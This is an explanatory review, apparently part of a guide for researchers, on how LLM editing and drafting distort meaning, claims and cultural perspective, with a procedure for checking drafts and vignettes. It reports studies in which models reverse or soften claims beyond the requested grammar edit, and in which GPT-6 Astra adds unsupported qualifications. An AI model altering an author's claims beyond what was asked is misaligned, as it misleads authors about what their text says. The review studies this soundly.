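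Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer markers than in their unaided email when they started from the direct draft, but moved by only 0.2 with the indirect one. Americans used 4.9 more with the indirect draft and moved by 0.5 with the direct one. Sakai and colleagues describe this as a larger influence from culturally mismatched drafts. A simpler explanation is that people barely edited. On average, more than 85% of each final email came from the draft. Anyone who keeps that much will end up near the draft's style, and those who started furthest from it will move the most. The drafts were the most sharply contrasting ones available, so everyday drafts should move people less. The scenarios were also invented, and people may edit more carefully when a real supervisor will read the result. Still, participants were free to change anything and left most of the draft alone, so authors who plan to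 "fix the draft afterwards" may change less than they expect.

### Does editing keep the meaning?

Two large studies seem to conflict on whether LLM editing preserves meaning. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLM editing narrows the range of styles while keeping the core content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLM editing changes the meaning, even when users ask only for grammar corrections.

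Sourati and colleagues scored more than 880,000 texts for the complexity of their writing and measured how widely the scores varied. After ChatGPT's release, the variance fell among Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science preprints. In the abstracts, it had been falling since 2018 but fell faster after the release. Other things also changed in those years, so they added an experiment in which GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT.

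The paper reports that variance fell by 21 to 50%. The largest fall was from 0.0091 to 0.0045, when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. Some individual results were outside this range. Gemini's grammar edits cut the variance of the abstracts by 18%, and Llama 3's raised it by 23%, from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

Rewriting also made it harder to infer an author's traits from a text. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict an author's age, gender, politics, personality and other traits from unedited writing, then applied them to the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average, and the new errors skewed toward classing Republicans as Democrats and authors as older than they were. A psychologist who studies essays that participants have polished with an LLM could mistake that shift for a characteristic of the participants. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*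 (2026) reports that traces of an author's first language also weaken when an LLM rewrites research abstracts. In that test the LLM rewrote every abstract in full, which few authors do, and the paper treats its result as an upper bound.

To check whether the rewrites preserved the content, Sourati and colleagues converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists match in direction and has a maximum of 1. The similarity between original and rewrite was above 0.95 in 87% of cases.

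Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and LLM revisions of 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021. The students had revised their first drafts after receiving comments from an expert, and GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku revised the same drafts. In embedding space, the students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars do not outweigh the disadvantages, so America is not ready. When Claude edited the grammar, it reversed the comparison to say that the disadvantages do not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America is not ready.

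The prompts in the paper's appendix explain part of the apparent conflict. The request that the paper calls "minimal" told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, not to make minimal changes. Claude's vocabulary moved further from the original under that prompt than under the general request to revise, scoring 0.57 compared with 0.48 on a scale where 0 means the same mix of words. The students' own revisions scored 0.2 to 0.3.

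The models were indeed prompted to edit grammar, but in the main analysis they also received the expert's comments, some of which concerned claims and evidence. With the comments, the grammar edits of GPT-5 mini and Gemini shifted the essays by 0.042 and 0.033 in one embedding. Without them, the shifts for all three models were between 0.010 and 0.013. So about two thirds or more of the shift occurred only when the models had comments that were partly requests for new content, and the remaining shift is small. The two studies' results on pure grammar edits may hardly differ.

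The similarity measure explains the rest of the conflict. An embedding reflects the whole text, and the sentence about outweighing kept its topic and nearly all its words, so swapping its two halves would hardly change the embedding. An abstract can have a similarity above 0.95 with its original and still have lost the "not" from its main finding. High similarity therefore supports the claim that editing preserved the topic, but it is weak evidence that editing preserved what the text said about that topic.

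Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a study with 100 people, who wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by those who relied heavily on GPT-4o mini were neutral 69% more often than essays by people with no access to it. However, only access was randomly assigned. Participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have used it more. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with the result as everyone else.

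### Reviews and the claims they reward

Peer reviews are also drafted and edited, and their wording affects other people's work. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review by a person and one that a detection program classed as fully LLM-generated. The generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the difference as a full point in their abstract, which these averages do not support. The generated reviews raised reproducibility more than twice as often and scalability 84% more often, while people were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity. Differences between papers cannot explain these results, because each paper received both kinds of review, but reviewers who have an LLM write their reviews may have different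 priorities from those who don't.

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when authors write with such reviews in mind. They asked 12 models, several of them current in late 2026, to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 pre-ChatGPT computer science papers so that each paragraph would hold up under peer review. They tracked claims rather than embeddings, using a separate model to list every claim in the original and judge whether the revision had kept, strengthened, softened, dropped or retracted it. That model also counted qualifications that the original did not support.

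| Writer | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words, results paragraphs | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |

The individual labels are rough, because the models that assigned them agreed only moderately. But the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the others is too wide to be explained by labeling errors, and newer models are not safer in this respect.

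The prompt affected how many unsupported qualifications the models added. When asked only to polish the text, none of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, raised unsupported qualifications above the level in the originals. The six models in that part of the study softened between 3 and 11% of claims. A prompt to address a reviewer's likely concerns produced the most qualifications. Asking for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph, with no mention of review, brought GPT-6 Astra to about 80% of the level it reached when asked to withstand review.

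Two doctoral students compared GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers to judge whether the added caution was warranted. Most of its retractions corrected the authors' overstatements, but most of the qualifications it added were unnecessary for a careful reader. AI reviewers scored the qualified versions higher, and the scores dropped when Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications. In a small test, human readers found the qualified versions harder to read.

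Older evidence points in the opposite direction. *SciZoom* (2026) counted hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" in machine-learning abstracts and found that they fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 per 1,000 words before LLMs came into wide use to 1.45 afterwards. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed level. This is only a correlation, and hedges might have declined for other reasons, such as tighter abstracts. Still, the two findings together justify the Kenyan team's "unknown". An edit can make claims too strong or too weak, depending on the model and the request.

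### An editing procedure

The following steps suit an author who has written a draft and wants help with the language. Such help can considerably benefit someone writing in a second language. Some of the steps are better supported by evidence than others.

1. **Record what must stay.** Before the edit, the authors list the main claims with their qualifiers, the numbers, and the terms that need exact wording. Rudkin (2026), in *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance*, calls this a claim-preservation contract and ranks it above journal style and brevity. If an edit would break it, the authors have to treat the edit as a change to the argument and decide on it openly. Rudkin offers this as a framework and does not claim that it improves papers.
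2. **Name the variety and the local terms.** The Kenyan team could ask for British spelling and add that "boda boda" must stay. Nayeem and Rafiei's and Navneet and colleagues' tests both found that a general instruction of this kind helps and leaves much undone, so a spellchecker set to the right variety should follow. Neither study tested a prompt that lists individual words.
3. **Ask for polishing only.** Liao and colleagues' comparison of prompts supports this step directly, at least for computer science papers. *Style over Substance?* (2026) contains a usable model for the wording: leave all claims, results, numbers, citations and technical terms unchanged, and revise only the phrasing. Authors who also want criticism can request a separate list of overstated claims and make any changes themselves. That keeps the useful part of GPT-6 Astra's caution out of the edited text until someone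 has judged it, though nobody appears to have tested the split.
4. **Compare the versions line by line.** The "compare documents" function of a word processor marks every insertion and deletion. Reading the new version alone is a poor substitute, because a fluent sentence with a missing "not" looks finished. None of the studies above measured how many changes authors catch in this way.
5. **Search for the words that carry the claim.** These include hedges (may, suggests, is associated with), negations (not, without, unless), comparisons (outweigh, more than), limits (in this sample, most) and every local term on the list from step 1.

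Here is what the comparison might turn up in the Kenyan paper. The sentences are invented.

| Draft | After the edit | What happened | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the labour ward" | "the labor ward" | American spelling | Restore |
| "Distance may contribute to missed visits" | "Distance contributes to missed visits" | Lost hedge | Restore |
| "Cost did not explain the difference" | "Cost helped to explain the difference" | Lost negation | Restore, and reread the whole paragraph |
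| "came by boda boda" | "came by taxi" | Lost local term, and a different fare | Restore, with a gloss for foreign readers |
| "Most women walked" | "Most women in this sample walked" | Added limit | Keep if the paper has not already said so |
| "proves that reminders work" | "suggests that reminders work" | Weaker claim | Keep, since the study had no control group |

The last two rows are a reminder that some changes to claims are improvements. The author's job is to notice them and decide.

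The same comparison completes the team's pilot test on 20 paragraphs from its earlier papers. If those paragraphs contain about 100 claims, and the model softens 3 to 11% of them as in Liao and colleagues' polishing test, the team will have only a few changes to examine. These may still be enough to show whether the model tends to weaken or strengthen claims. Suppose ten claims changed in strength and nine of them became weaker. If weakening and strengthening were equally likely, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time. The team can then replace "unknown" in its dependency list with "too weak", and check the real manuscript for weakened claims first.

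## How to check a draft for a Western point of view

Comparing versions line by line works only when an author wrote the first draft, because a model's first draft has no original to compare with. Suppose the Kenyan team asks an LLM for a two-page background section on why rural women miss antenatal visits. The draft may reflect Western values, for instance by treating a mother-in-law's say only as a limit on the woman's freedom. It may take its facts from global health reports and omit what Kenyan counties have published. It may also attribute missed visits entirely to individual knowledge and cost, leaving out theories that start from how governments have run the clinics since colonial times.

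Values, facts and theories need separate checks because correcting one does not correct the others. For example, a draft full of Kenyan statistics can still rely entirely on theories developed elsewhere.

### Values: models on a map of cultures

The best-known evidence on values comes from the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries by how their people answer international surveys. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and national pride, to secular-rational ones.

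Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put five OpenAI models on this map. They used ten survey measures: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, willingness to sign petitions, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality can be justified, whether abortion can, and two indices, of autonomy and of "post-materialist" priorities. They averaged each country's answers and standardised them. Principal component analysis, a method for compressing many variables into a few, then finds the weighted sum of the ten that separates the countries most (PC1), and a second, uncorrelated sum that separates them most in what remains (PC2). The coordinates are

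x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01,

where the constants only match the scale to the published map. Tao and colleagues then asked each model to answer the same questions as an average human being and applied the same weights. All five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models from American, European and Chinese developers, including one built for Arabic. Two models refused at least one question and so could not be placed on the map. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half, and their average position was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues reported. Their positions varied much more on the vertical axis, from −1.72 to 3.96. Two small Chinese models were so far towards the secular end that they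 fell outside the plotted area.

### How much noise is in the map?

A model's answer to a survey question can change when someone asks again or rewords the instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad compared this noise with the differences between models. For model m and question q, they define the noise-to-signal ratio as

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers over ten runs of the same prompt. σ_prompt is the standard deviation over 30 wordings of the instructions, which combine three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person". σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. If these are 0.4, 1.4 and 1.5 on a ten-point question, the ratio is (0.4 + 1.4)/1.5 = 1.2, so the noise in one model's answer exceeds the typical difference between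 models.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that could be scored, and above 2 for 14 of them. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of its ten questions. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11.

The threshold is strict because adding the two kinds of noise gives an upper bound. If they are independent, the combined noise is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example above, that is 1.46, and the ratio falls to 0.97. The ratio also describes a single answer, and an average over 30 wordings is much steadier.

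These results undermine claims that rest on one prompt, such as "model A is closer to Sweden than model B". They don't undermine the finding that the models share a Western lean, because σ_culture measures how far the models differ from one another, not how far they are from Kenya. If all 12 models gave almost the same Western answer, σ_culture would be close to zero and the ratio would be enormous, even though the lean would be clear. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that a low ratio shows only that an answer is consistent, not that it reflects a culture. Every question was in English, so the lean could look different in Arabic or Chinese.

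### Advice for ten countries, and the case of Japan

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice in free text, which is closer to a drafted paragraph than ten multiple-choice answers are. The models responded to ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or whether to challenge a manager, for people from ten countries. Two other LLMs scored each of the 840 responses from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a baseline for the country, taken from the World Values Survey.

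On average, the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey baseline. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan it was −0.43, meaning the advice was more group-minded than the baseline. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype of Japan in the training text.

There is reason to be cautious about the baselines, though. Each dilemma's baseline comes from one survey question, rescaled to run from 1 to 5, and several national averages are exactly 1.00 or 5.00. The paper explains these as averages at the end of the answer scale, which could happen only if every respondent chose the same extreme answer. It looks more as if the rescaling stretched the national averages to fill the scale. Japan's baseline is 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas. No response can score above 5, so Japan's gap on those four could only be zero or negative. Nigeria has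 two baselines of 1.00 and two of 1.09, which have the opposite effect. The paper recalculated Japan's gap without the marriage and gender dilemmas and got −0.48, but that figure still includes two dilemmas with a baseline of 5.00.

The raw scores avoid this problem. When the prompt was in English and named the country, advice for someone from Japan averaged 3.50, the same as for China and Mexico, compared with 4.40 for Germany. Stretching a scale does not change the order of the countries on it, yet Japanese respondents were the most accepting of divorce of all ten populations. A stereotype is therefore a plausible explanation, even if −0.43 is not a trustworthy measure of it. A draft about a non-Western country can thus describe the place as if it were the United States, or as a caricature.

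*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) found signs of both problems on a larger scale. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average ratings for each of 90 societies in a survey of more than 25,000 people, who rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as talking or flirting, are in ten situations. The spread between societies in the models' estimates was 43 to 49% of the spread in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, and for a typical situation their estimates had a correlation of between 0.23 and 0.33 with the survey. They did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about how countries differ on those.

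When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were closest to their own estimates for the United States in three cases out of four, and second closest in the fourth. Americans' actual ratings ranked only between 4th and 24th closest of the 90, so the default reflects the models' picture of America more than Americans' actual views. A draft that compares norms in Kenya and Tanzania will probably make the two countries look too alike, and may get the direction of the difference wrong.

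### Facts: how varied are the claims?

A missing fact is harder to notice in a draft than a value the reader disagrees with. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured what they call epistemic diversity, the variety of distinct claims about the world in a set of texts. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, which included people and events from 12 countries. Another LLM split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other.

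Counting the groups would give a claim that appears once the same weight as one that appears a thousand times. Wright and colleagues therefore used Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. Suppose a set of drafts offers four explanations for missed visits. Distance accounts for 70% of the mentions, and cost, rude staff and farm work for 10% each. The first term is 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250, and each of the other three is 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230. They add up to 0.940, and exp(0.940) is about 2.6. The drafts contain four explanations but are only as varied as a set with 2.6 equally common ones. If the shares were 40, 20, 20 and 20%, the result would be about 3.8, and with four equal shares it would be exactly 4.

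Sample size matters too, because a larger sample turns up more rare claims. Wright and colleagues therefore cut their samples down to the same level of completeness before comparing them. They estimated completeness as roughly one minus the share of claims that occurred only once.

Diversity rose from one generation of models to the next in every family except Qwen. GPT-5, the newest model tested, had the highest diversity score, 2,621. The baseline, the top 40 Google results for each topic, scored 3,110, or 19% more. Later models may have closed this gap. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more of the standard account.

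To see whose knowledge the models used, Wright and colleagues matched the claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models' claims reflected the English articles significantly more in five of eight countries, and did not reflect the local-language articles more in any of them. This may be partly because the requests were in English, and English articles may also contain more claims to match. Either way, someone who asks in English will tend to get the English-language account of another country's history.

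A high diversity score does not guarantee a good draft. Without retrieval, responses about Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were more varied than those about most other countries. But the formula counts false claims as well as true ones, and models are known to invent more about places with little documentation online. The score also doesn't depend on which claims are present, so a background section on antenatal care could score well and still omit a point that Kenyan midwives would expect to see.

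### Theories: the development questions

McKenna and Tshuma's *Insidious by Design* used story prompts to study stereotypes, and also examined which theories appear in models' answers. It asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot four questions: how the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds differ, how African countries can achieve development, what developing countries need, and how aid organisations should work in Africa.

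None of the models' answers mentioned Samir Amin, an Egyptian economist who argued that the world economy keeps poorer countries dependent; Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and theorist of colonialism; or Achille Mbembe, a Cameroonian political theorist. They also omitted the historian Walter Rodney's 1972 argument that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment. One answer from Claude mentioned Dambisa Moyo's *Dead Aid*, but only as a sign that people disagree about aid. The answers typically included a warning that terms such as "underdeveloped" are problematic, then used them in a standard account of infrastructure, governance and human capital.

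The authors call this study exploratory. It covers only 16 answers, collected between September 2025 and February 2026, mostly from free versions of the models. Even if the answers were independent, finding no mention of Fanon would be compatible with a true mention rate of up to 17%. The study also has no baseline. A short answer to a general question might name no theorists at all, and the article does not count the Western theorists the models named. The absence of Rodney's argument is more telling than the absence of his name, because an answer can use a theory without citing it. An omission matters more in a literature review, whose readers expect it to cover the main positions, than in a quick reply to "What do developing countries need?"

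### A coverage check

As the development questions suggest, any team can check a draft by deciding what it should contain and then seeing whether it does. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) formalize this idea in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* by defining coverage as the share of a list of valid answers that appears in a model's output. When they asked models to write about a famous physicist 100 times, the models named only about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, and most often Einstein.

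As with the dependency list, the team should write this list before anyone runs a prompt. For the Kenyan study, the list could come from reviews by East African authors, county health reports in Swahili, and a conversation with a local midwife. It should also include positions from international reviews as a baseline, which the development study lacked. If a draft omits local and international positions equally, it may simply be short.

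Next, the team requests several drafts with the same prompt, each in a new conversation, because one draft can miss a position by chance. If a model includes a position in half of its drafts, five drafts would all miss it only about 3% of the time. Two people then mark which positions each draft contains. They should count a position only if the draft offers it as an explanation, not if it merely mentions the topic. The result might look like this (the positions and counts are invented).

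| Reason for missed visits | Where the team found it | Drafts that include it |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic is far away | International reviews | 5 of 5 |
| Transport and care cost too much | International reviews | 5 of 5 |
| Women don't know the benefits of early visits | International reviews | 4 of 5 |
| Staff have scolded women or their relatives | East African review | 2 of 5 |
| Older relatives help decide when a visit is needed | Kenyan interview study | 1 of 5 |
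| Visits clash with the planting season | County report in Swahili | 0 of 5 |

The international positions appear in 14 of 15 possible places and the regional ones in only 3, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The team should also note any reasonable position in the drafts that isn't on the list, since the list has gaps too.

The model may still be able to produce a position that is missing from all five drafts. Kirsten and colleagues found that ten ordinary requests for a member of some profession produced an average of only two to four different valid names, depending on the model. Every model they tested produced more when asked for several names at once or for alternatives in follow-up messages. So before changing anything else, the team could ask, "What other explanations do researchers in East Africa give?" It has to verify the answers, because asking for more also produces errors.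 When Kirsten and colleagues kept asking for new names, 22% of the rounds added no valid one, and 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5 were invalid.

### Does it help to name the country?

The team can now change the prompt one step at a time, repeating the check after each change. Most evidence on such changes comes from survey questions, so it is only a rough guide to how they will affect a background section.

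Naming a country in the prompt usually helps a little. Tao and colleagues found that it brought the answers of OpenAI's later models closer to the survey data for 71 to 81% of countries. The wording also matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 101 questions from the World Values Survey, measuring how far a model's answers were from those of real respondents on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was initially between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each prompt, written in a local survey language, reduced it on average across 13 countries, including Kenya. A negative number means the answers moved further away.

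| Model | Local language only | "I am from …" | "Answer as if you are from …" | "How would someone from … answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction about other people worked best for three of the four models, but even GPT-5.4's distance from the population's answers fell by only about a fifth. Some of the remaining distance isn't error, because a single answer can't match a divided population. If half of a country says yes and half says no, either answer is 0.5 away.

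The gains were largest on religion, and most models also improved on gender roles. On trust in institutions and on democracy, the gains were small or negative. GPT-5.4, for example, greatly overestimated trust in institutions in India. Kenya was among the countries where naming the country helped most, but the Kenyan team is studying whether women trust clinic staff, which is closer to trust in institutions than to religion or gender roles.

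*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the benefit depends heavily on the wording and that some countries remain hard to match. Naming a country also risks caricature, because, as *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) notes, the name can steer a model towards what people say about the country rather than what its people think. For the draft on antenatal care, "What do Kenyan researchers give as reasons for missed visits?" is therefore a safer request than "Write this from a Kenyan perspective", though nobody appears to have compared the two.

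### Does it help to write in a local language?

Changing the language alone helps less than one might expect. In the survey test by Wedgwood and colleagues, it moved three of the four models' answers slightly further from those of the people who speak the language. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) argue more generally, in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, that a model's skill in a language does not ensure that it represents the speakers' culture well.

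Eriksson and colleagues got somewhat better results when they named the society and also translated the prompt. For 16 societies, this raised the correlation with the survey by 0.04 to 0.12. It also made the models' answers differ more between societies, which removed 22 to 69% of the shortfall in spread. But these larger differences were not always more accurate. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models reproduced the real difference between them in either English or Arabic.

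The effect also varies by place and by model. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared English with local-language prompts in seven countries and found almost identical average scores for cultural sensitivity (both 47.5%). The local language did better in Spain, France and Germany, and English did better in Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan, though the differences were only about one to six points. The paper suggests that English did better outside Europe because much of the detailed commentary on those countries is in English. In Jeripity Venkata's test, using the person's own language as well as naming the country made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) reports that effects on the style of personal advice also vary substantially between models. A Swahili prompt is worth trying, but the Kenyan team has no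 good reason to assume it will make the draft more Kenyan.

A model's country of origin is an unreliable guide to whose views it reflects. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared small American, Polish and Chinese models with survey data from the three countries. None matched its home country best, and the Chinese model's worst results were for Chinese respondents. Further training on the five worst-matched groups improved the Polish model's results for those groups, but its largest errors then moved from older Americans to older Chinese people. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also reports that American values persist in Chinese models.

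### Does it help to supply documents?

Retrieval gives the model documents found by a search, which changes the facts available to it. In the study by Wright and colleagues, retrieval raised the average diversity score from about 940 to 1,600, while the search results themselves scored about 3,110. But topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than topics from the other countries. The search ran from the United States, and topics gained more when the search results for their country were more varied (a correlation of 0.73). Retrieval with a standard web search may therefore be least helpful for the countries that a draft is most likely to cover poorly.

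The Kenyan team can avoid this by choosing the documents itself, starting with the East African review, the interview study and the county report. It still has to check how the model uses them. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that when sources in different languages disagree, models favour some languages over others, with a consistent bias against Russian. If the Swahili report gives the planting season as the cause and an English review gives a lack of knowledge, the model may favour one explanation because of the language it is written in. Asking the model to report each source's explanation separately would at least make the disagreement visible.

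Once the team has supplied these documents, it can no longer use the original list to measure the model's lean, because the prompt now contains the missing positions. The team can instead compare each document with how the draft uses it. If the county report devotes a chapter to the planting season and the draft gives it half a sentence after three paragraphs on awareness, someone on the team should write the part on the planting season.

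## How to check examples and case descriptions for stereotypes

The Kenyan team can check a background section against published documents, but it can't check its vignettes that way because the patients are invented. The same problem applies to teaching cases, survey scenarios, invented user profiles (personas) and descriptions of village scenes. Authors don't always test such text before they use it. *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry* (2026) warns that a model asked for a heart attack patient may default to a middle-aged man, but the study did not systematically check its own cases for demographic bias.

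A stereotype can be a wrong frequency, as when one group has a disease in too many of the cases, or a stock portrayal, such as a rural patient who is always poor and never makes decisions. The team can find a wrong frequency only by counting, because each case is believable by itself. But a set with the right number of rural patients can still portray them all the same way, so the team has to check for both.

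### Wrong frequencies

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, ran the test that later studies copied. They had GPT-4 write 1,000 short patient presentations for each of 18 diagnoses by running ten prompts 100 times each. They then compared the patients' race and gender with published US figures. With 1,000 presentations per diagnosis, they had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of seven percentage points.

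Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry. Of the 1,000 sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 described, 966 were Black, including 810 Black women. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect men and women about equally, it described men far more often. It generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, but overrepresented them in hepatitis B and tuberculosis cases.

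*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with two "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It counted a condition as misrepresented if the generated share of any group was more than 20 percentage points off. The GPT-4 figures come from the original study.

| Model | Conditions misrepresented by race | Conditions misrepresented by gender | Median excess of Black patients |
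|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 points |

The intermediate steps suggest a cause. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group and chose a patient to match, without citing any numbers. This confuses a group's risk with its share of patients. If a group makes up 13% of the population and gets a disease at twice the rate of everyone else, it accounts for 0.26/(0.26 + 0.87), or 23%, of patients. A model that always picks the higher-risk group will use that group in 100% of its cases, even though no individual case is wrong.

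A newer model can make smaller errors on average but also make some in the opposite direction. In Krieger, Hameed and colleagues' *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* (2025), GPT-4 wrote about men too often in 14 of 15 heart and circulatory conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o wrote about men too often in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and about women too often in the other four. Chinese models also produce unrepresentative cases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) compared cases from three of them with China's national data and found too many patients who were male, Han, highly educated and well paid. In one model's hypertension cases, 79.2% of patients were men, compared with 42.4% in the national data.

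Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on the leading models of late 2026, so a team that uses one of these models needs to do its own count.

### Stock portrayals

McKenna and Tshuma's *Insidious by Design* examines 96 stories written by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. For each of 12 names, each model completed two openings, one about getting out of bed and one about collecting a matric certificate, South Africa's school-leaving qualification. The contrast between Nompilo Tshuma's hardship and Schalk's plans recurred in stories with other Black African and Afrikaans names. Black male characters often had dead or missing fathers, and stories about women dwelt on feelings and relationships.

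The pattern is plausible, but the quoted stories are weak evidence for it. Mthokozisi straightens his sheets, so his story evidently starts from the opening about getting out of bed. Schalk plans to thank his teachers and register for university, which fits the opening about a school certificate, although the article's introduction presents his story as a completion of the getting-out-of-bed opening. A story about a school certificate is more likely to mention university, whatever the character's name. Mthokozisi also has a notebook with a business idea and a list of goals, which another reader might have counted as plans. The article describes no blind coding, and each combination of name, opening and model seems to have produced only one story.

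A persona changes some kinds of text much less. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, write 270 introductions to research articles in the role of British or Chinese academics. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes as it writes, identified the persona's nationality with 97% accuracy, but one given only the words did no better than guessing. Hedges appeared in 6.6% of the "British" sentences and 8.3% of the "Chinese" ones, a difference that chance could easily produce, and no other feature of grammar or stance differed reliably.

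Since the prompt stated the nationality, the first result may only show that the model retained information from the prompt. The visible text matters more to a researcher, and it was nearly interchangeable between the two nationalities. Someone who requests an introduction "by a Chinese postdoc" to get a second perspective may therefore get the same one again. But this was one small model writing in a formal genre with little room for personal detail, so the finding may not apply to vignettes, which consist mostly of such detail.

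### Why a model can reject a stereotype and still write one

Asking a model about a stereotype is a poor way to test whether the stereotype will appear in its writing. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first asked GPT-4 direct questions, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, hadn't worked hard enough to keep their job. When a question didn't give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

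They then used tasks that don't mention prejudice. In one, the model assigns each word on a list to one of two names or groups. With the names Julia and Ben, and equal numbers of wedding words and office words, the score is

bias = (wedding words given to Julia ÷ all words given to Julia) + (office words given to Ben ÷ all words given to Ben) − 1.

If Julia gets five wedding words and two office words, and Ben gets two wedding words and five office words, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A complete split along stereotyped lines scores 1, and an even mix scores 0. In tests run in spring 2024, eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were on average biased on 19 of 21 stereotypes. When GPT-4 had to choose who should lead which workshop, it tended to give Julia the one on weddings and Ben the one on management.

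*What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, suggests an explanation: the preferences a model learns in post-training largely disappear on prompts unlike those the training covered. "Are women bad managers?" probably resembles many training examples, while a request to allocate two workshops does not.

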